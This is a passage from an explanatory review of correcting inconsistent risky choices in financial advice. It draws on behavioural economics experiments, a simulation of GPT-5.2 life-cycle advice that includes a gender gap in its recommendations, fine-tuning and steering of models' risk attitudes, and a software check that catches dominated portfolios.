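Infante and colleagues give another argument against correction. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, a method known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists are treating a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists describe the shell in detail, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons, or why its reasoning should produce complete and consistent preferences.

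In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, people who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to double its value. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine giving him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If the reasons for each option still don't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by letting position decide. Even this improved Joe would then have no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

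A defender of correction can reply that the case against a dominated purchase rests only on attitudes the client actually has, such as a belief that the odds are even and a wish for more money, and not on an inner agent. The purchase conflicts with these attitudes, and the client can confirm them before the adviser corrects anything. In the cafeteria, by contrast, Joe has no further attitude that settles the matter.

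Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because the prices rank the tariffs regardless of what the customer thinks. A client who pays 100 for a lottery they could buy for 82 is much more like these customers than like the owner of the mug. The comparison holds only if the two portfolios really are the same product to the client, so it supports correcting choices in the laboratory more firmly than correcting those of someone whose job depends on the outcome.

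Their critique is stronger against attempts to correct a client's attitude to risk. A client may have no settled view on how much expected return to give up for safety, so an adviser who reports a ρ of exactly 0.5 may be adding precision that the client's preferences lack.

### What people endorse after reflection

Whether people regard such choices as mistakes is partly an empirical question. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied it in a three-stage experiment with 110 subjects, mainly students at Ohio State University.

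In the first stage, subjects saw general rules of choice, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have their choice made by the rule or to make it themselves. The rules included dominance, independence and four other standard axioms, along with the opposite of each. The opposites, such as always picking the dominated lottery, were there to show how many people would accept any rule that an experimenter offered. In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, taken from earlier studies in which people had often violated the axioms. In the third, they saw every case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

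| | Dominance | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who selected the rule | 90% | 83% |
| Subjects who selected its opposite | 9% | 14% |
| Those selecting the rule who then violated it at least once | 85% | 75% |
| Conflicts between the rule and a subject's choices | 194 | 96 |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 29% | 34% |
| Dropped the rule | 21% | 16% |
| Left the conflict in place | 49% | 47% |

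The remaining 1% and 3% of conflicts ended in some other combination of changes.

People overwhelmingly accepted dominance as a general rule, which supports correcting a client's dominated choices, but how they resolved conflicts between the rule and their own choices supports it less. They changed the choice in only 29% of conflicts with dominance, and about half the time they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%, but simpler axioms such as transitivity account for much of that difference.

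Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against concluding from these figures that people are more committed to independence, because the questions differed in number and in how serious the violations were. Dominance and independence also both involve mixtures of lotteries, and subjects may not have understood why their choices broke the rule even after reading an explanation. Fatigue may also have contributed. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

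Some evidence also suggests that people change their choices to fit whatever rule they have selected. The few subjects who had selected the opposite of dominance changed their choices to fit that rule in seven of 16 conflicts (44%). The sample is small and these subjects were probably confused, but the result makes the 29% for dominance harder to interpret as considered agreement.

An adviser may need to do more than name the rule. A client is more likely to see the problem when told that "the same even chance of $16 or $10 was available for 82" than when given a general statement of stochastic dominance.

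### Why independence is more contested

The most famous case of someone changing their mind about an axiom concerns independence. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built a version of expected utility theory on axioms of his own, gave the usual inconsistent answers when he first saw Allais's problem. He then laid the four gambles out as tickets in a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
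|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12–100, the last column, and the first two columns are identical across the pairs. Savage decided that the last column was irrelevant, switched to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

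Others have not found the argument so persuasive. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and Tversky also showed each of 29 subjects an argument for the opposite position and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, and violating independence remained the most common response, though the choices were hypothetical.

Researchers later repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. Of the 60 who had violated independence, 32 switched after reading the argument for independence. Of the 87 who had respected it, 31 switched to the Allais pattern after reading the argument for that pattern. The overall share of people violating independence was about 41% both before and after. At first the violations went in both directions about equally often, but afterwards 50 of the 61 fitted Allais's pattern. After reflection, people seem to have dropped the violations that nobody defends and kept,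 or even adopted, the ones that Allais thought reasonable.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 participants that focused on independence. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the opposite rule were 31% and 22%, so the revisions are almost no evidence that people saw more merit in independence than in its opposite. Participants with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about as often as they dropped independence (27% against 30%). Those with below-average scores changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%).

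An adviser who accepts independence and sees an Allais pattern can conclude that one of the client's choices should change, but not which one. As Infante and colleagues point out, expected utility theory permits choosing Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4, but it doesn't favour either pair. Savage could have restored consistency just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2. Dominance doesn't raise this problem, because a dominated purchase has a definite fault and the adviser can see from the prices what the client could have had instead.

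Another argument for independence uses a two-stage lottery. Suppose the organisers announce that the winning ticket is among the first 11 before asking for a choice. In both pairs, the choice is then between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. A person who considers only the remaining possibilities must go against one of the two Allais choices. Defenders of Allais can answer that sticking to an earlier plan is sensible, and that the risks a person has already run may still matter. The argument is also weaker for a client who makes a single purchase and waits for the result.

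Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a more permissive standard. Buchak argues that a rational person must settle how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and how much weight to give to the chance of doing better than the worst case. Expected utility theory sets that weight equal to the probability. Buchak lets it vary from person to person, using the same formula as rank-dependent utility. A 1% chance of nothing can then matter more when the alternative is a sure fortune, because risk is a feature of the gamble as a whole. A person who plays only once may care more about the worst outcome than an average over many plays would imply.

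Buchak, Allais, Savage and Gul all rule out dominated options, which is the best reason for an adviser to treat the two kinds of departure differently. With two equally likely payoffs, a client with a β of 0.5 gives the better payoff a weight of 0.4, and Buchak would count this as a legitimate attitude to risk. An adviser who replaces the 0.4 with 0.5 takes a side in an unresolved dispute about rationality, whereas pointing out a dominated purchase relies on a principle that both sides accept.

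### Correcting the measurement before giving advice

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for advisers who want to apply expected utility. Their main example, as Infante and colleagues describe it, is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical medical gambles, but they are inconsistent with expected utility, and the doctor cannot go back over them with the patient. Bleichrodt and colleagues would therefore fit cumulative prospect theory to the answers, because it describes how people actually choose. They would then keep the fitted utilities, remove the distortions of probability and the extra weight on losses, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

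The correction can be large. Suppose the patient said they would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a complete cure. Setting the utility of death at 0 and of full health at 1, expected utility theory implies that the patient's current health has a utility of 0.90. Under prospect theory, the cure is a gain from current health and death is a loss, so the patient's answer means that

w⁺(0.9) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × U,

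where U is the utility of current health, w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight on losses. With the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.17 and λ is 2.25. This gives a U of about 0.65.

The doctor would now approve an operation with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death, since 0.80 is more than 0.65. But the patient said they would accept at most a 10% risk of death. The corrected advice serves the patient better if their caution came from misjudging small probabilities, but if they meant what they said, the doctor is overruling them on a matter of life and death. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that expected utility is the right standard and that inconsistent answers are measurement errors. Infante and colleagues question this assumption, since the patient may have no underlying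 preferences that fit expected utility. A chatbot has less reason to rely on the correction when it can ask the client what they want.

### One client, four recommendations

The same approach works for the client who bought 16 units of A and 10 of B. Suppose the client also made two undominated purchases: 26.3 units of A and 9.5 of B at prices of 2 and 5, and 32 of A and 4.5 of B at prices of 2 and 8. Gul's formula fits both purchases when ρ and β are each 0.5. An adviser who fitted ordinary expected utility would need a ρ of about 0.90 for the first and 0.71 for the second, and would mistake part of the client's disappointment aversion for a more sharply curved utility function.

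The client faces prices of 5 and 2 again and asks for advice. An adviser that copies the client recommends the earlier purchase. A second adviser treats that purchase as a mistake but respects the client's disappointment aversion, β. A third also corrects the mistake but, following Bleichrodt and colleagues, sets β to zero. A fourth maximises expected value and recommends spending everything on B. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each recommendation, first with the client's own β and then with a β of zero.

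| Adviser | Units of A and B | Value with β = 0.5 | Value with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 16 and 10 | $12.23 | $12.82 |
| Corrector, keeping β | 9.5 and 26.3 | $15.20 | $16.84 |
| Corrector, removing β | 5.7 and 35.7 | $14.63 | $17.50 |
| Expected-value maximiser | 0 and 50 | $8.00 | $12.50 |

Copying the dominated purchase costs the client about $3 by the client's own formula and more than $4 by expected utility. The dispute over independence matters much less here, because choosing the wrong corrector costs only 57 cents if disappointment aversion is a legitimate taste and 66 cents if it is a bias.

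The expected-value maximiser never recommends a dominated portfolio, but its advice is the worst of the four on both measures. An even chance of $50 or nothing is worth less to this client than the dominated purchase. GPT-5 gave the same kind of advice as the maximiser when it had no client data.

An adviser could therefore recommend 9.5 units of A and 26.3 of B, mention the riskier portfolio as an alternative, and explain what was wrong with the earlier purchase. If the client replies that A pays out only when their employer shuts down, the adviser should redo the calculation with the lost salary included.

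## What goes wrong in financial advice, and what improves it?

People who ask a chatbot for financial advice usually describe their situation in a few sentences rather than giving it a table of past purchases. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who follow such advice from GPT-5.2 throughout their adult lives. Most of the faults concerned how much to save, when to spend savings and how much risk to take. Dominated choices were a small part of what went wrong.

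### A lifetime of advice

The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. They kept the prompts from 952 of them. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they picked a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency and gold. Random draws of pay, job loss and market returns then determined the person's position a year later.

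The benchmark is an expected-utility maximiser with the same luck. It gets utility from each year's spending, discounts later years, and knows the odds of losing a job, dying early or suffering a market fall. Its utility function has the same power form as that of Kim and colleagues' simulated clients, so ρ again measures risk aversion. The researchers also tried an "academic" prompt that listed the person's age, income, balances and work history, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and reminded GPT-5.2 of a professional adviser's duties.

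By this standard, the advice is better than what people do now. A third of the respondents own no shares, and in every age group more than 20% have less than $10,000 in savings. If they followed the advice, over 99% would own shares and nearly everyone would have more than $10,000 by age 30. In the July 2026 version of the study, Choukhmane and colleagues report similar results for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

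The advice still departs from the benchmark in several ways:

| | Respondents' prompts | Academic prompt | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 15% | No rounding |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% of savings or less | Over 85% | 9% | Almost none |
| Fall in spending after losing a job | About 50% | Smaller | Close to none |
| Share of market-driven portfolio drift left in place | 101% | 100% | About 0% |

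GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting and had to answer in 200 words or fewer, which may have encouraged rules of thumb.

### Dominated plans and matters of taste

One of these departures is a dominated choice, but only under the benchmark's assumptions. Nobody in the simulation lives past 89, so someone who withdraws 4% of their savings at 89 leaves 96% unspent, which they could have spent that year without giving up anything earlier. That plan is dominated for a person who cares only about their own spending, and almost none of the respondents mentioned leaving money to heirs. Real retirees don't know which year will be their last, so a reserve has some value to them as insurance against a long life.

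The small holdings of individual stocks and cryptocurrency are nearly dominated. Choukhmane and colleagues set the returns so that these assets never improve the trade-off between return and risk. A mix of bonds and diversified funds can therefore give a higher average return with the same standard deviation. This is mean-risk dominance, not stochastic dominance, because a single stock can still pay more than the whole market. The loss is small, since people who held these assets kept only 2–3% of their wealth in them.

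The heavy saving reflects an attitude to time more than to risk. The preferences that best reproduce the advice have a ρ of 5.2 and a discount factor of 1.044. A discount factor above 1 means caring more about a dollar of spending next year than a dollar now. The ρ is ordinary for research of this kind. It is not comparable with the median of 0.451 from the budget experiments, because people there were choosing between gambles over a few dollars rather than between standards of living.

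Halving one's spending after a job loss isn't dominated either, because it leaves more money for later. But it is hard to reconcile with such a high ρ, because the simulated people had enough savings to avoid it. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year for nine years and $25,000 in one year of unemployment. With enough savings, it could have spent $47,500 in each of the ten years. Ignoring interest and impatience, a household with a ρ of 5 would find the uneven pattern only as good as a steady $39,800 a year, which is 16% less than $47,500. With a ρ of 2, the loss would be about 4%.

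Portfolio drift is harder to classify. After a boom, stocks make up a larger share of a portfolio, and the benchmark policy is to sell some to restore the original balance. Keeping them brings more risk and a higher expected return, so neither policy dominates. Someone who tolerates more risk as they get richer might even want the drift. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest more simply that the drift happens because the advice is usually about where to put new savings, with little about existing ones.

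The advice also depends on the gender of the person asking. Prompts written by women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller share of risky assets. To find out why, the researchers took prompts that didn't mention gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Prompts written by women led to a risky share 0.92 percentage points lower whichever label was added, and the female label lowered it by another 0.54 points. None of these portfolios dominates another, and those with a smaller risky share also carry less risk, so the wealth gap doesn't measure lost welfare. Still, if a man and a woman with identical circumstances and tastes get different advice, at least one of them gets advice that fits less well.

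The study reports costs as differences in wealth and spending, without an overall figure for lost welfare. Its simulation also leaves out the choices in which savers most often face dominated options. In one sample reply, GPT-5.2 told a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to pay off expensive debt before investing, claim an employer's full pension contribution and keep fees low. If two funds hold the same shares, the one with the lower fee pays more whatever the market does. But the simulated people have no debts, employer contributions or competing funds, so this part of the advice doesn't count towards the benchmark.

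### Dominated health plans

People do choose dominated options when real money is at stake. In a 2017 study, the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor found that many employees at a large US company had picked dominated health insurance plans. In an invented example, two plans cover the same treatment. One has a premium of $1,500 and a deductible (the amount the patient pays before the insurer does) of $1,000, and the other has a premium of $2,200 and a deductible of $500. The second plan is dominated because its premium is $700 higher and its lower deductible saves the patient at most $500.

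| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with $1,000 deductible | Total cost with $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,500 | $2,200 |
| $800 | $2,300 | $2,700 |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,700 |

The lower deductible saves at most $500 but adds $700 to the premium, so the second plan is worse in every row. Risk aversion can't justify choosing it, although it looks like the cautious choice. This is state-by-state dominance, a stricter condition than the stochastic dominance in the budget experiments. Buyers can easily miss it because they have to add the premium to the bills to see it.

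Details missing from the menu can change which plan is better. US employees often pay premiums from untaxed income. If the tax rate is 30% and the deductible is paid from taxed income, the extra premium costs $490 after tax, and someone with high medical bills comes out $10 ahead with the low deductible. An adviser needs to know whether the client pays each from taxed or untaxed income before calling the low-deductible plan a mistake.

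Health plans would make a good test for language models, because a model has to work out for itself that one plan is dominated, and past choices may favour that plan. Researchers could show a model several years in which an employee bought the dominated plan, then ask for a recommendation at new premiums. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) examines the related question of how well AI systems match a particular decision-maker when choosing insurance. A system that does this well could still recommend a dominated plan, because the decision-maker may choose one by mistake.

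### What a prompt can change

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Bini and colleagues found human-like biases in 12 models, then added one sentence telling each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

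More detailed instructions did not reduce the models' biases on three questions related to prospect theory. One version told the models to list the possible levels of wealth, find the utility of each, weight it by its probability and add up the results. Another instead summarised prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes, which cut rational answers by about 29 points. The models may have imitated the human behaviour in the summary. All 12 models date from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so newer ones may follow long instructions better.

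The academic prompt in the life-cycle study was also long, but it improved the advice. This may be because the model was newer and much of the prompt gave facts about the person and the economy, whereas Bini and colleagues' additions described how to reason or the mistakes people make. The academic prompt lowered the implied discount factor from 1.044 to 0.99 but left the implied ρ almost unchanged, at 4.7.

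In their sentence, Bini and colleagues ask the model to apply expected utility but don't specify whose utility function to use. The academic prompt adds the client's circumstances. To advise on risk, a model also needs the client's preferences, and stating them may work better than leaving the model to infer them. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which language models' recommendations changed far more with risk preferences than professional advisers' recommendations did, though the models' recommendations also varied a good deal at random.

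An instruction to maximise expected value would be clearer than one to maximise expected utility, and a model that followed it would never recommend a dominated option. But the model would also advise against almost all insurance. Suppose a client has $50,000 in savings and a $300,000 house with a 0.2% chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $600 and insurance costs $900, so an expected-value maximiser would not buy it. A client with logarithmic utility would pay up to about $1,360. Neither option dominates the other, so a test for dominance would not detect this mistake.

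### Training or steering a model's attitude to risk

Developers can also change the model itself. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means they adjusted its internal weights with further training, to choose according to a quadratic utility function. For each training menu they calculated how strongly the model should favour option A:

target log-odds of A over B = κ × [(μ_A − μ_B) − β × (R_A − R_B)].

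Here μ is an asset's mean return, R is the sum of the squares of its standard deviation and mean, β is risk aversion, and κ sets how decisive the choices should be. Training reduced the squared difference between the model's log-odds and the target.

Suppose A has a mean return of 10% with a standard deviation of 40%, while B has a mean return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. R is then 1,700 for A and 125 for B. With κ = 1, the target probability of choosing A is 99% for a nearly risk-neutral target (β = 0.0001) and 11% for a more cautious one (β = 0.0045).

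On menus that were not in the training data, the two trained models behaved as if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall just outside the intervals calculated from their reported standard errors. The misses are too small to matter for most choices. Training also nearly removed the bias between identical options. The effect of adding an irrelevant third option shrank in the nearly risk-neutral model but grew in the cautious one, whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

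Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. They had Google's Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles paying $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one, so the gambles the model most preferred came up most often. They then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that predicted how strongly it preferred each gamble. Adding this vector to the model's activity should make it take more risk, and subtracting the vector should make it take less.

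Steering made the model bolder or more cautious on average across four test problems, such as a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A vector built only by contrasting words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the choices. None of the four problems contains a dominated option, so they don't test whether strong steering would push a model into choosing one. There is also no formula for converting a client's ρ into a steering strength. The preferences that Zhu and colleagues found in Gemma didn't resemble expected utility or cumulative prospect theory, so steering changes how much risk the model takes without giving it a particular utility function.

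Both methods, as tested, give the model one risk attitude for all clients. Fine-tuning could in principle give it a particular client's attitude, but someone would first have to measure that attitude and then train a version of the model for that client. For simple portfolio problems this would be roundabout, because once the client's β and ρ in Gul's formula are known, a short program can calculate the best purchase exactly. The language model can then be used to question the client and explain the result.

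### Testing an adviser before relying on it

Kim and colleagues offer guidelines for people who study or use language models as advisers:

- Test the model on new problems, and report how much welfare its advice would cost the client.
- Report both how close the advice is to the best choice and how well it reflects the client's underlying preferences.
- Cover a wide range of preferences and show where the model does worst, because a good average can hide clients it consistently fails.
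- Compare the model with simple statistical methods that use the same choice history.
- If the model's grasp of the client seems weak, ask the client for more information or fall back on a cautious recommendation.

Comparing the language model with simple methods helps show whether bad advice comes from the model or from the client's history. If the simple methods succeed where the model fails, as happened with disappointment aversion and GPT-5, the history contained enough information and the model didn't use it. If the simple methods fail too, the history may be too short or too uniform. Advice that changes a lot when the prompt changes slightly is a warning sign that the model has inferred the client's preferences poorly, as are estimates of those preferences that change erratically as the history grows.

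An adviser can learn a lot from one well-chosen question. If the adviser knows only that a client bought mostly A when A was cheaper, the most useful question is what the client would buy if B were much cheaper.

It also takes some thought to decide what counts as cautious. In the budget experiment, the obvious choice is to buy equal amounts of both assets, which is never dominated and carries no risk. At prices of 2 and 5 and a budget of 100, this guarantees the client $14.29. For a client with the median human preferences, the best purchase is worth about $17, so the cautious choice loses 16% of that value. The loss is only 6% for a disappointment-averse client whose β and ρ are both 0.5, but about a third for a bold client with a β of 0 and a ρ of 0.2. An average over these three clients would hide the largest loss, which is the reason for mapping the worst cases.

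### A check for dominated recommendations

Software can catch dominated portfolios before the client sees them. With two equally likely states, the procedure has three steps:

1. See whether the recommendation contains more units of the more expensive asset. If not, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, swap the two quantities. The client gets the same lottery for less money.
3. Spend the saving on more of either asset or both.

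Suppose A costs 5, B costs 2, and a model given a record of a client buying mostly A recommends 19.5 units of A and 1.25 of B. Swapping the quantities, to 1.25 units of A and 19.5 of B, reduces the cost from 100 to 45.25 and leaves 54.75 to spend. The table shows three ways to spend it and the cash value of each result to the bold client (β = 0, ρ = 0.2) and the disappointment-averse one (β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5).

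| Portfolio | Units of A and B | Bold client | Disappointment-averse client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommendation | 19.5 and 1.25 | $9.35 | $5.94 |
| Swapped, saving spent on B | 1.25 and 46.9 | $21.07 | $11.62 |
| Swapped, both amounts scaled up equally | 2.8 and 43.1 | $20.67 | $13.13 |
| Swapped, saving spent on equal units of both | 9.1 and 27.3 | $17.71 | $15.19 |
| Bold client's best purchase | 0.5 and 48.8 | $21.16 | $10.35 |
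| Disappointment-averse client's best purchase | 9.5 and 26.3 | $17.48 | $15.20 |

Every repair is a large improvement for both clients, and the software can guarantee such an improvement without knowing their attitudes to risk, though it needs to know them to pick the best repair. Spending the saving on B is nearly ideal for the bold client, but it gives the other client almost a quarter less value than the best purchase would.

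For the same reason, the check does not catch advice that is unsuitable but not dominated. A recommendation to put the whole budget on B would pass, although it is worth only $8 to the disappointment-averse client. The check also tests one recommendation at a time, so it misses recommendations that contradict each other when none of them is dominated.

The swap also assumes that the odds are known and that a dollar is worth the same to the client in either state, which the adviser should confirm before making the swap. Most financial advice doesn't come with exact probabilities. Without them, a check can compare only options that differ in a clear way, such as two funds that hold the same shares at different fees, or two health plans whose total costs it can compare at every level of medical bills.

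Developers should record every repair. A model that recommends 19.5 units of the expensive asset has probably misread the client, and swapping the quantities corrects the portfolio but not the misreading. The same misreading may affect other recommendations in the batch, including those that passed. A dominated recommendation is therefore a good reason to follow Kim and colleagues' last guideline and ask the client another question.
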